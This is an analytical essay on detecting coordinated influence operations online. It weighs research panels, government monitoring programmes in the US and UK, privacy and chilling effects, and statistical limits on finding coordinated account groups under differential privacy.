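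Researchers can correct for this by giving underrepresented groups more weight. Suppose a campaign reached 2% of people aged 65 or older and 0.5% of everyone else. Given the national age distribution, it reached 0.83% of the population, but a panel with the Observatory's age distribution would show about 0.6%. Counting each older member about three times corrects the estimate, but makes it depend heavily on the panel's 210 older members, of whom only about four would have seen the campaign. The correction also assumes that older people who install tracking software have feeds like those of older people who never would.

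Weighting can do little to correct the German TikTok project's sample. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Politics on TikTok*, which covered 681 of the project's donors, found that only 3.7% of the videos in the average feed had a hashtag indicating political content. About 80% of donors voted for the Greens or the Left, and they rarely saw videos from channels affiliated with the far-right AfD. If an operation had targeted AfD voters, these donors would mostly have missed it. The project acknowledged this limitation, and the University of Zurich's *Political content on tiktok* (2025) also says the data are not representative.

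### People who never agreed to take part

Participants can consent to researchers seeing their screens, but the people whose posts appear there have not consented. In the 2016 study, 1,496 people gave permission, and the researchers collected 1.2 billion posts by the accounts those participants followed, about 800,000 per participant. Using a panel reduces the number of people whose reading habits researchers can see, but not necessarily the number whose writing they collect.

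Donated files raise a more serious problem because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they may contain private conversations and information about people outside the study. One tool they describe, Dona, deletes message text in the participant's browser and passes on only details such as times and lengths. Similarly, to measure exposure to a known operation, software on the participant's device could compare the feed with a list of the operation's accounts, send researchers the number of matches and discard the rest. The 2016 study could have measured exposure to Russian posts this way, although comparing it with exposure to news and politicians' posts would have required longer lists.

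The Observatory keeps individual records on its own computers, and approved researchers can take away only aggregated results. New members must correctly answer at least five of seven questions about the consent form. Any published result must include at least 30 participants, so if only three members had seen a campaign, researchers couldn't publish anything about their ages or politics. These are good protections, but the Observatory also keeps participants' data indefinitely, even after they withdraw. Participants agree to this in advance, but their friends may never learn that the records exist.

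### Seeing a campaign without seeing who runs it

A panel seldom shows who is behind a post. In the tap-water case, a participant's screen would show a worried resident complaining about the water, but not the eleven phones. Panels also detect coordination poorly because they capture only a fraction of each account's activity. If participants' screens captured a random 1% of the contractor's posts, they would capture both posts in only about one co-action in 10,000.

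Both large studies therefore relied on the platforms to identify the operators. Twitter had not explained publicly how it identified the Russian accounts, and Meta gave the researchers only limited information about how it decided which accounts belonged to a network. Meta discloses the networks it removes for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but it often does not disclose other deceptive networks. The profit-driven networks in the 2020 study reached more Facebook users than the political ones, but an independent panel would have had no list of their accounts to look for.

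When a list does appear, it may come months after the campaign, and researchers can use it only if they have kept the old records. *Data donation in the LISS panel* (2026), a presentation about a Dutch survey panel, contrasts extracting only the items researchers currently need with keeping everything except identifying information for future use. The first approach protects participants and their friends much better, but the second is far more useful for studying an operation nobody has discovered yet. Keeping that much data requires a growing archive of what people read and what their friends wrote.

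## The case against general monitoring of public speech

Opponents of general monitoring would rather nobody built an archive of public speech. They argue that surveillance systems stay in place when governments change, so any safeguard is only as reliable as the next government to control the system.

A city government that can search for the contractor's 200 accounts can use the same method to find 200 residents campaigning against the water company, and it may well be more interested in the residents.

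Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, calls the gradual spread of a system to new purposes "mission creep"; others call it "function creep". In *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023), the group's director argues that the concept of "wrong information" is open to abuse without serious safeguards. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects to proposals to scan everyone's private messages because they treat the whole population as suspects. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, doubts that monitoring social media achieves much. Its 2019 report *Social Media Monitoring* pointed to US Department of Homeland Security pilot programs, which gave little evidence that reading visa applicants' posts identifies dangerous people.

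### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025 the US State Department launched Catch and Revoke, a program to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. It included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, according to Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025). The software also scans news reports and other public information and flags people for further investigation, according to *'Catch and Revoke' Program Takes Off* by the law firm Jackson Lewis.

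The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, describes a joint effort by the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice. EFF says reports suggest that the agencies look for "pro-Hamas" sentiment, "antisemitic activity", and even conduct that merely seems hostile. Most people would call some of this support for terrorism and some of it opinion about a war.

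Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that month that the government had revoked at least 300 visas, according to a Brookings report quoted in Schneier (2025), *The Trump Administration's Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance*. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 accounts, the government reviewed more than 60 accounts for each visa it had revoked by then, even if every revocation came from these reviews.

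The authority came from immigration law, which lets the secretary of state revoke visas and seek the deportation of people whose presence he considers harmful to foreign policy. Nobody needed a warrant to read public posts. Since 2019, visa applicants have also had to list their social media accounts, officially for security screening. That requirement presumably made them easier to find. The State Department has since told student visa applicants to make their accounts public.

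The courts have mostly ruled against the government. In September 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts found that deporting people for their political views violated the First Amendment. *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (Moore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 another federal judge ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally used immigration law to silence international students, including those who write for student newspapers. Three labor unions are challenging the surveillance itself, and on 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused the government's request to dismiss their case (EFF, 2026).

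Catch and Revoke is strong evidence that a government can use software to search public speech for opinions it dislikes. But it wasn't built to find influence operations, so it doesn't show function creep in counter-influence work. The British case comes closer to showing that.

### What the British units recorded

Britain's government formed a team to counter disinformation in 2019, partly out of concern for elections, and revived it in March 2020 for the pandemic. It became the Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU). Storey (2025), the civil servant who oversaw it, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that it dealt only with risks to public health, public safety and national security. Staff and contractors searched public posts for keywords, not for people. When they incidentally collected personal data, they anonymised it where possible and kept it for no more than two years. The unit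 did not ask platforms to act on posts by politicians or journalists, and she said criticism of government policy was not its focus.

Carlo (2026), who directs Big Brother Watch, gave the same inquiry a very different account. Her group had helped public figures demand copies of the data that the CDU and related units held on them. The related units included the Cabinet Office's Rapid Response Unit and the army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare. The AI company Logically worked for the CDU under contracts worth about £1.9 million, according to Storey.

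| Person | What drew attention | Who recorded it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline Lucas, Green MP | A news article about her complaint that Boris Johnson had lied | Logically, for the CDU | In a report on false narratives about local elections |
| Alexandre de Figueiredo, vaccine-confidence researcher | A post saying that mass vaccination of children had risks | Logically, for the CDU | In a report on possible breaches of platform rules |
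| Mark Johnson, Big Brother Watch | A link to a petition on Parliament's own website | Logically, for the CDU | In a disinformation report |
| Carl Heneghan, Oxford professor | An article asking whether the limit of six people at gatherings was arbitrary | Rapid Response Unit | Flagged to other departments |
| Jennifer Rankin, Guardian journalist | Accurate reporting on Britain's absence from an EU purchasing scheme | 77th Brigade | As "malinformation" |

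A CDU report from May 2020 also described posts by the Conservative MP David Davis as "highly critical of the government". It didn't say which posts, but Davis had been questioning the model behind the lockdown.

Both accounts can be largely true. A search for "vaccine passports" returns posts by anyone who writes about them, including the MPs who oppose them. The rule protecting politicians and journalists covered what the unit sent to platforms, so it did not keep them out of internal reports. The unit did not start putting its practices into a single compliance policy until autumn 2021 and finished in March 2023.

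The government has admitted one clear mistake by the Rapid Response Unit, which called the broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer a "known vaccine sceptic" in a report sent to 64 British officials and to counter-terrorism officials in the United States. She was vaccinated and had often spoken in favour of the vaccines. The government apologised and acknowledged that the description was neither accurate nor impartial.

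The 77th Brigade is the most worrying example for anyone who wants to detect influence operations. The Ministry of Defence said the brigade's work was internationally focused, but a former member told Carlo that soldiers collected posts by people who appeared to be British, on the theory that anyone whose profile didn't state a real name and nationality could be a foreign agent. The theory has some basis, since foreign operators do pose as locals, but applied consistently it would allow the army to read almost everyone's posts.

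In a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament, a minister said that the CDU's legal authority came from Article 6(1)(e) of the data protection law, which covers tasks in the public interest. Big Brother Watch considers this inadequate. The Law Gazette reports the group's claim that the government set up the units without a proper legal basis, and adds that they flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge.

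Official reviewers have been much less concerned. In reply to an information request, the data protection regulator said it had treated the matter as an "incident" and had not opened a full investigation (ICO, 2024). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's April report on vaccines (2026) found nothing unlawful or inappropriate in principle about the monitoring, according to GB News' *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*. Big Brother Watch complains in *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance* (2026) that the report left out the evidence Carlo submitted.

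The records support the charge of mission creep, since an official report on disinformation should not list a parliamentary petition. They don't show that ministers set out to build a list of critics. Sloppy keyword searches and contractors who had to fill a weekly report would explain much of what Carlo found, though ministers' intent may not matter much to the people in the reports.

### After the pandemic

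The government closed the Rapid Response Unit in 2022 and renamed the CDU the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. Under the new team's written rules, described in Big Brother Watch's *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024), staff may search for content but may not repeatedly target individuals, and they need ministers' agreement for sustained monitoring of a topic. Big Brother Watch also reports that the number of posts the government flagged to platforms had fallen by 95% since its investigation, which suggests that publicity reduced the flagging.

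The flagging continued after Peter Kyle became technology secretary in July 2024. Cook reports in *Secretive Whitehall 'spy' unit used by Government to target social media posts* that officials working for Kyle sent videos with "concerning narratives" about asylum seekers and unequal policing to platforms including TikTok.

Governments can keep notes on critics without a disinformation unit. A body linked to the Home Office recorded 77 "observations" of people and organisations criticising Prevent, the government's counter-extremism scheme, in the year to February 2025. *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026) says it isn't clear whether the body used automated tools. Anyone could collect 77 posts by hand in an afternoon, so a ban on detection software would probably not have prevented this.

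In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" attacks by hostile states. The defence secretary promised that the government was not interested in policing domestic dissent. Hurfurt, who led Big Brother Watch's investigation, points out in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* (2026) that the public heard a similar promise about the 77th Brigade. Jankowicz replies in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (2026) that there is no evidence of censorship by the new centre, but she also thinks Burnham should have said plainly what it would not do. She is right about the evidence, since the centre is too new to have done anything wrong, but Hurfurt is also right that a minister's assurance deserves little trust when the last one proved false.

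### Whether people say less when someone watches

The best-known evidence on chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading for fear of surveillance, comes from June 2013. That month Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. After the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on how he measured the drop, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show a similar drop, though interest in terrorism might have faded for other reasons.

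In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskier terms fell relative to the others, though only by a few percent.

Both studies measured what people read and searched for, while Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) looked at speech. About 250 people read a post about US airstrikes and said how willing they would be to comment on it. Some had first seen a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. Those who believed they were being watched, and who thought the surveillance was justified, became less willing to speak when they felt that most people disagreed with them. The experiment measured only intentions, and participants gave up little by staying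 silent in a survey.

Together, these studies make it likely that surveillance chills some lawful behaviour, but none of them tested a system for detecting influence operations. Average effects also don't show which people stop speaking. A citizen who posts about tap water risks almost nothing, while a student on a visa could lose the right to stay in the country. The unions suing over Catch and Revoke surveyed their members and say that many who knew about the program changed their social media activity. The unions have an interest in that result, but it is not surprising.

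### The separate charge of censorship

Many American conservatives argue instead that counter-disinformation work is itself censorship, because officials and researchers identify posts that platforms then remove. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, written under the Republican senator Ted Cruz, accuses the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, of pressuring social media companies and becoming "the Thought Police".

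Reading posts and suppressing them are separate acts. A researcher can map an operation without asking anyone to remove a post, and an official can request a removal without monitoring anyone if a citizen reported the post. The charge of censorship is strongest where a government asks for the removal of lawful speech. In April 2020, for example, Britain's Rapid Response Unit asked Facebook to "urgently" remove a courier's friends-only post about his route delivering Covid tests. Storey told the inquiry that contacting platforms was not part of the unit's job, but the emails Carlo obtained show that it did so.

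In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about the pandemic and elections. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled against them six to three because they couldn't show that the officials had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The court therefore didn't decide when persuasion by officials becomes unlawful coercion, and both sides still cite the case.

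The campaign against this work succeeded outside the courts. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which tracked false claims about elections, had lost its leaders and most of its staff by mid-2024, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the program and said its work on child safety would continue. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, suspended CISA staff who worked on election disinformation, closed the State Department's office for countering foreign manipulation, and announced cuts to the intelligence agencies' center on the same subject.

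In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the head of the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that once had a £114,274 contract with the CDU. A wider policy denies visas to foreigners who have worked in disinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation. Techdirt reports that a federal court ruled against the policy in July 2026, and summarizes the decision as finding that the State Department was itself engaging in censorship.

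The United States government abandoned counter-influence work in the name of free speech, closing the units that looked for foreign manipulation. But it kept reading foreign students' posts, and the closures did nothing to limit the monitoring that civil-liberties groups object to most.

### Others are already watching

Defenders of monitoring reply, correctly, that the posts are public and that companies and hostile states already analyse them. In 2021 the Rapid Response Unit paid £75,600 for a year's use of Brandwatch, a commercial tool that sorts posts by mood and estimates the demographics of the people in a conversation. Any large advertiser can buy the same tool, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably build its own.

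But an advertiser can't cancel a visa. The companies also aren't an alternative to government monitoring, because governments are among their customers. People would not have privacy from everyone if governments refused to monitor them, but that doesn't mean a government with police and border guards should have the same view of their speech.

A better reply is that without outside monitoring, only platforms and manipulators would know what is happening. Storey gives good examples of harm that a government could hardly ignore. In 2020 people damaged mobile phone masts after false claims linked 5G to Covid. In March 2022 the Russian embassy in London claimed on Twitter that actors had posed as victims of the attack on a maternity hospital in Mariupol. Twitter removed the post after the CDU reported it.

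Neither example required records on ordinary people, though. A count of posts would have shown the 5G rumour spreading, and the embassy posted under its own name. Storey also mentions a Russian network of 65 Facebook and 243 Instagram accounts that attacked Western vaccines. Finding that network did require comparing accounts, but it was Meta that removed it. The reply is therefore a convincing argument that somebody outside the platforms should be able to check, but a much weaker one for giving government departments a searchable feed of what citizens write.

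### If only totals leave the platform

If platforms ran all the detectors themselves and released only totals, this would remove the worst feature of both cases, that officials obtained names. Nobody could revoke a student's visa on the basis of a total, and Logically couldn't have put Johnson's petition link in a report.

Restricting monitoring to aggregate data would not stop officials from putting pressure on critics, because the government could still choose which opinions to count. In November 2020 the Rapid Response Unit flagged a Daily Mail article that questioned the data behind the lockdown. The unit cited an aggregate figure, the article's 6,600 social media engagements, and urged health officials to contact the newspaper. It identified no error in the article but worried that it might "affect compliance" with the rules. The health department called the article misleading in a public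 post, which it later deleted.

The individual records would also still exist, and governments can demand them. US immigration authorities have used administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval, to try to unmask people who criticise them online. Truthout reports at least six such cases from 2025, based on an obscure 1930 law, and says EFF has sued for records about the subpoenas. If a platform had already grouped accounts that act together, the same kind of demand could cover the whole group. Deleting these groupings after each investigation and legally limiting who may request them would help.

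Sending the government only totals may not reassure users either. They can't see whether a platform sends a total or a list, so people who fear a list may stay silent even if the platform sends only a total.

Keeping only totals would also make abuse harder to discover. The British records came to light because individuals asked for their own data and found their names in it. Under its rules, the successor team is supposed to hold less personal data. Big Brother Watch welcomes this for privacy but notes that such requests are now far less likely to succeed. If the team kept only totals, people who made these requests would find nothing. An outsider would have to inspect the team's searches, and British officials have resisted such scrutiny. Big Brother Watch sent them at least 20 information requests about the CDU. They refused 19 in full and answered one with heavily redacted minutes.

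## Whether aggregate data can reveal a coordinated group

Releasing totals alone is useful only if an operation shows up in them. Suppose an operation has 500 accounts that each post about a topic ten times a day, adding 5,000 posts to the daily count. For a topic like a national election, the daily count might have a standard deviation of 10,000, so the operation would add half a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. The same operation would add nearly 17 standard deviations to the count for a topic like a city's water supply, where the standard deviation might be only 300.

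Totals therefore work best on small, steady topics. This makes them a good complement to volunteer panels, which perform worst on local campaigns.

### What privacy noise costs

Differential privacy requires added noise, which makes the counts less exact. Suppose the platform counts at most ten posts per account per day across all topics and promises a total epsilon of 1 for 30 days of daily counts. Each day then gets an epsilon of 1/30, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 10 divided by 1/30, or 300, and a standard deviation of about 424. On the small topic, where ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 300, the combined standard deviation is √(300² + 424²), or about 520.

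| Accounts, each posting ten times a day | Large topic, with or without noise | Small topic, no noise | Small topic, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 9.6 |

Each figure is the number of standard deviations the campaign adds to one day's count. Noise makes no practical difference on the large topic, where the campaign was undetectable even without it. On the small topic, noise hides the 50-account campaign, but the largest campaign is still obvious.

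A deviation of 1.7 would not be much use even without noise, because monitoring many topics requires a high threshold to limit false alarms. If an analyst watches 10,000 topics like the small one and accepts one false alarm a day, a campaign needs about 110 accounts to set off the alarm without noise and about 270 with it. These figures assume that ordinary counts follow a bell curve. Real counts have more extreme days because news comes in bursts, so the true numbers are probably higher.

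Longer campaigns are easier to find. If the 50 accounts keep posting for all 30 days, and the days vary independently, the noisy daily counts combine to give a deviation of 5.3. A single monthly total would raise the deviation to 8.8, because the platform would add noise only once. But a monthly total would arrive too late to help during a week-long campaign.

The platform can also use less noise if it accepts a slightly weaker guarantee. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a formula for converting an amount of bell-curve noise into epsilon and delta, the small allowance for rare failures. With a delta of one in a million, the daily noise falls from 424 to about 230, and the 50-account campaign stands out by 1.3 standard deviations instead of 1.0. The improvement doesn't change which campaigns an analyst would find.

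None of these numbers show that anyone is coordinating. A burst water main would produce a much bigger jump than the contractor's 200 accounts. An analyst can use a count to identify a topic that deserves a closer look, but needs other evidence to find out why the count rose.

### Why small groups stay hidden

Differential privacy hides small groups as well as individuals. If the privacy parameter for one account is ε, removing that account from the data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing a group of *k* accounts one at a time changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the group's privacy parameter is *k*ε.

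No detector that uses only the published results can therefore find the group more than e^(kε) times as often as it gives a false alarm. This extends the limit for one person that *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008) proves. With an epsilon of 0.01 and false alarms 5% of the time, the ceilings are:

| Coordinated accounts | Combined epsilon | Highest possible detection rate |
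|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 13.6% |
| 500 | 5 | No limit (the formula gives more than 100%) |

No detector for the group of ten can do much better than one that raises the alarm at random on 5% of days. For 500 accounts, the bound no longer limits how well a detector can do, but a detector may still miss the campaign in a busy topic.

In the monthly example, 50 accounts have a combined epsilon of 1.67 on any one day, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would find them at most 26% of the time. Over the whole month their combined epsilon is 50, which places effectively no limit on the detection rate.

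The guarantee gives ten neighbours who agree to complain about the water the same protection as ten fake accounts, and a campaign by 500 real residents is as visible as a contractor's campaign of the same size. This seems acceptable, because a total reveals that many people were active without revealing who they were. Conveniently, if the platform sets epsilon per account, a contractor with 200 accounts has a guarantee 200 times weaker than a resident with one.

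### Comparing distributions before looking at accounts

A distribution contains more information than a count. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) designed a detector that examines distributions first and accounts only afterwards. They tested it on product reviews, where the distribution is how many reviewers gave each star rating.

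For each batch of reviews, the detector receives a histogram of the ratings, the number of reviews and a reference histogram from the product's past. It measures the difference between the two histograms with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a product's past ratings were 10% one star, 10% two stars, 20% three stars, 30% four stars and 30% five stars. A new batch of 30 reviews has the same percentages until someone changes its six three-star ratings to five stars. A fifth of the reviews have moved by two stars, so the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

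Honest batches also differ from the reference, because 30 reviews rarely match the percentages exactly. In this example, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.24. The detector subtracts this, leaving evidence of 0.16. Without the subtraction, evidence would accumulate against every product over time. In a simulation with no attackers, the uncorrected distance averaged 0.045 per batch, and the corrected distance was close to zero.

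Once the detector has fixed the evidence for every batch, it opens the participation logs and gives each account a score:

account score = sum over batches of (number of reviews by the account × evidence for the batch)

Everyone who reviewed the product in a suspicious batch gets the same addition to their score, whether honest or not. An honest reviewer's positive and negative additions should mostly cancel out, but an account that keeps appearing in distorted batches accumulates a high score.

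The scoring stage needs account-level data, so the full method can't run on aggregate data alone. It also needs participation records for all batches, not just the suspicious ones. Fixing the evidence first helps stop an analyst from choosing suspects and then looking for evidence to fit them, but it doesn't reduce the number of people whose records the platform has to process.

### The Amazon experiments

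Guo and colleagues planted artificial attackers in real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In the main experiment, they changed six of the 30 ratings in a batch to five stars and assigned those reviews to invented accounts. They measured success with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen comparison account. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

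| Experiment | Counting each account's reviews | Score from distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Each attacker reviews one product | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| Each attacker reviews 16 products | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Attackers against twins with the same history | 0.500 | 0.744 |
| Same, but the average rating stays unchanged | 0.500 | 0.909 or 0.967, depending on the distance measure |

The rise from 0.500 to 0.797 comes entirely from reusing accounts, because the fake reviews stayed the same. But simply counting reviews worked much better in that comparison, evidently because few real reviewers appeared in several of the batches. The twins remove this advantage because each attacker's twin reviews the same products at the same times in a copy of the data without the attack, so the two accounts are equally active.

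The last experiment changed ratings in pairs while keeping each pair's sum the same, for example by replacing two three-star reviews with a one-star and a five-star review. This changed the distribution of ratings but not the average. The Wasserstein distance gave 0.909, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of difference, gave 0.967. This is good evidence that a platform should publish distributions as well as averages.

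An investigator has no untouched copy of the data, however, and the results were much weaker in a single stream of reviews. With about 1.68 million real accounts in the ranking, an investigator would have to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the attackers, compared with 907 when ranking accounts by their number of reviews.

Ordinary change in reviews is an even bigger problem. The average evidence was 0.104 in later batches with no planted attack, while the attack added only 0.076 on average. A monitor that treats positive evidence as a sign of manipulation would therefore flag products whose reviews had changed for innocent reasons. The problem may be worse on social media, because political conversation probably changes faster than opinions about kitchenware.

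A weak attack can even make a batch look more normal. Guo and colleagues varied the number of ratings they replaced on a subset of products where nine replacements were possible. The ROC-AUC was 0.838 with nine replacements, 0.514 with six, and 0.182 with three, so with three the attackers looked less suspicious than their twins. The added five-star reviews had moved batches back toward the products' usual ratings. A water company could deliberately use the same effect during a real scare by buying enough praise to restore the usual mix of opinions.

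The experiments also used exact histograms. One review can change the distance in a batch of 30 by up to 4/30, or 0.13. Hiding that change at an epsilon of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.19, more than twice the average effect of the attack. In a batch of 3,000 reviews, the standard deviation would be 0.0019. A private version of the method would probably need large batches, which may not be available for an obscure product or a city's water supply.

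The method excludes one-off attacks and accounts that operators discard after one use. That is a serious gap now that AI makes accounts cheap to run. But the exclusion applies to the account scores. Disposable accounts can still distort a distribution, and that distortion may reveal manipulation even if nobody can trace it to those accounts.

Some coordination doesn't distort anything. When Guo and colleagues made accounts act in fixed teams but left the ratings alone, the distributions scored 0.500, while a simple measure of repeated joint activity scored 1.000. When they changed ratings but scattered the attackers at random, the distributions scored 0.748 and joint activity scored 0.500. In a mixture of both attacks, adding the two scores gave 0.874, compared with 0.750 for joint activity alone. The two methods evidently detect different operations, so neither can replace the other.

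### Scoring pairs of accounts

In an October 2026 paper, Iannucci and colleagues asked how large and how closely coordinated a group must be before a test can detect it. Like other co-action methods, theirs starts with pairs of accounts that acted on the same item, but it uses no fixed time window. For each shared item, it measures the average gap between the two accounts' actions. It then generates 100 random versions of the actions under a null model and counts how many have an average gap at least as short. If *r* do, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/101.

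After combining the p-values for all the items that a pair shares, they calculate

score = −ln(p) − 1

A pair with a p-value of 0.37 scores about 0, and one with a p-value of 0.01 scores 3.6. If the null model is right, the scores of uncoordinated pairs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The signal strength of an operation is the average score of the pairs inside it.

Whether accounts look coordinated depends on what the null model treats as chance. If the model leaves out daily routines, two residents who both post after work look coordinated. So do two who share breaking news within a minute of each other, if the model leaves out how the news spread. Iannucci and colleagues tried four null models on 26 labelled operations from Twitter. They examined 199 cases, most of which covered a single kind of action within one operation, such as reposting or using hashtags.

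| What the null model preserves | Share of cases in which detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| Only the period in which that kind of action took place | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Each account's dates and usual hours | 54% |
| The times at which people in general acted on the item | 36% |

Twitter's operations are the same in every row, and only the definition of chance differs. A strict model counts some of the coordination as chance, while a lenient one flags ordinary routines. The model based on each item's spread was also limited because many posts and links had only two sharers in the sample, too few to show how an item normally spreads. A platform with complete data would have this problem less often, which is another reason to run the tests there.

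None of the four models accounts for both personal routines and popular items. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of accounts with what would be expected from their activity and the popularity of the items, and combine evidence from several kinds of behaviour. They say this identifies suspicious connections more accurately, though the results vary between operations.

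### How strong the signal has to be

With a score for every pair, finding an operation means finding a block of raised scores in a huge table. The table has a row and a column for each of *n* accounts, and the *k* coordinated accounts could be anywhere in it. Iannucci and colleagues derive the signal strength that three tests need:

- The scan test examines every possible group of *k* accounts and needs a signal of 2√(ln(n/k)/(k − 1)).
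- The spectral test uses the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that rises when many accounts have high scores with one another. It needs √n/(k − 1).
- The sum test adds up all the scores and needs √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1)).

| Coordinated accounts | All accounts | Scan | Spectral | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.41 | 5.0 | 36 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.61 | 10 | 143 |
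| 200 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The sum test shows most clearly why small groups are hard to find. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and the sum of their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 707,000. A group of 100 accounts has only 4,950 pairs, which would need an average score of 143 to raise the total by one standard deviation. Iannucci and colleagues cap scores at 20, so this can't happen. A group of 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs, so an average of 1.4 is enough.

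The scan test is much more sensitive, but it is infeasible to run because it checks every possible group, and there are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 accounts from a million. The practical limit is therefore the lower of the spectral and sum thresholds. Even with unlimited computing power, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 34% when the signal is below about 0.12 for a group of 1,000 accounts, or 0.43 for a group of 100.

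Real operations often had stronger signals than that. Their average signal was 2.57 with the null model that preserves only each account's active period, and 0.73 with the one that preserves its usual hours. Among a million accounts, the smallest group that the practical tests could find is about 390 accounts at the first strength and about 1,370 at the second, so they would miss the contractor's 200 accounts in both cases.

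The coordinated accounts would be much easier to find among the 10,000 accounts that post about the city's water, where a signal of 0.36 is enough. Narrowing the search to a topic helps more than any improvement in the tests could, and it keeps the other 990,000 people out of the search. These are strong reasons to use totals to choose a topic before comparing accounts.

These thresholds are approximate because they assume that every pair of accounts has something in common, while most pairs on a real platform don't. Those pairs add no random variation, so the true thresholds for the spectral and sum tests should be lower. However, the benchmark's biases may make the measured signals too high.

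In theory, combining evidence from several kinds of action also lowers the thresholds. If an operation is equally visible in seven kinds, each threshold falls by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. But Iannucci and colleagues found that, in practice, a typical pair had only 1.34 kinds of action to compare, and different parts of an operation did different things. No operation was easy to detect from the combined evidence unless it was already easy to detect from one kind of action.

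### Dense clusters that were not the operation

The theory was good at predicting when detection would fail. Where it predicted that detection would be hard or impossible, the spectral method's median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at most 0.04. Where it predicted that detection would be easy, the median was between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the null model.

The software nearly always found a dense cluster, even when the theory predicted that detection was impossible. With the null model that preserves each account's active period, the theory predicted this in ten cases. A significance test confirmed unusual structure in all ten, but none of the spectral method's clusters matched the operation better than a random selection would have.

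When Iannucci and colleagues combined all kinds of action, only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the typical cluster belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. The rest were control accounts. The signal in these clusters was also 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the operation's, so some ordinary users looked more coordinated than the paid or state-backed accounts. These users may have been fans, campaigners or people who followed the same news, but the scores can't be used to tell these groups apart.

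A platform could truthfully say that it had found a statistically significant group of coordinated accounts on almost any topic. An aggregate announcement of this kind would therefore tell the public almost nothing, although it would protect everyone's identity.

### What could leave the platform

The scan, spectral and sum tests all need account-level data inside the platform. Even the sum test, which produces a single number, requires comparing pairs of accounts. How the tests work suggests that only the result needs to leave the platform, but nobody appears to have shown this with a real operation on a live service.

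Research on private network analysis supports the inference that aggregate data can reveal a coordinated group. *Private Graph Property Testing* (2026) develops differentially private tests for whether a network has a given property. The simplest way to protect a yes-or-no answer is to reverse it at random some of the time. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the chance of a reversal as 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% when ε is 1 and just under 5% when ε is 3.

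As with flagged accounts, even a 5% error rate can make most "yes" answers false when operations are rare. If one topic in 100 contains an operation and the underlying test is perfect, a hundred answers will typically include one correct "yes" and about five false ones. Asking again would reduce the errors but use up more of the privacy budget.

Publishing a number without exposing individual accounts is harder than publishing a yes or no. In a network of a million accounts, each account belongs to 999,999 pairs. If each pair can score up to 20, one account could change the sum by nearly 20 million, while the sum test has to detect a change of about 707,000. Enough noise to hide one account's participation would therefore hide the operation too. Hiding a single pair would take almost no noise, but an outsider might then learn that a particular person belongs to a large coordinated group.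 The platform could limit how much any account contributes to the sum, but this would also weaken the evidence against an operation's most active members.

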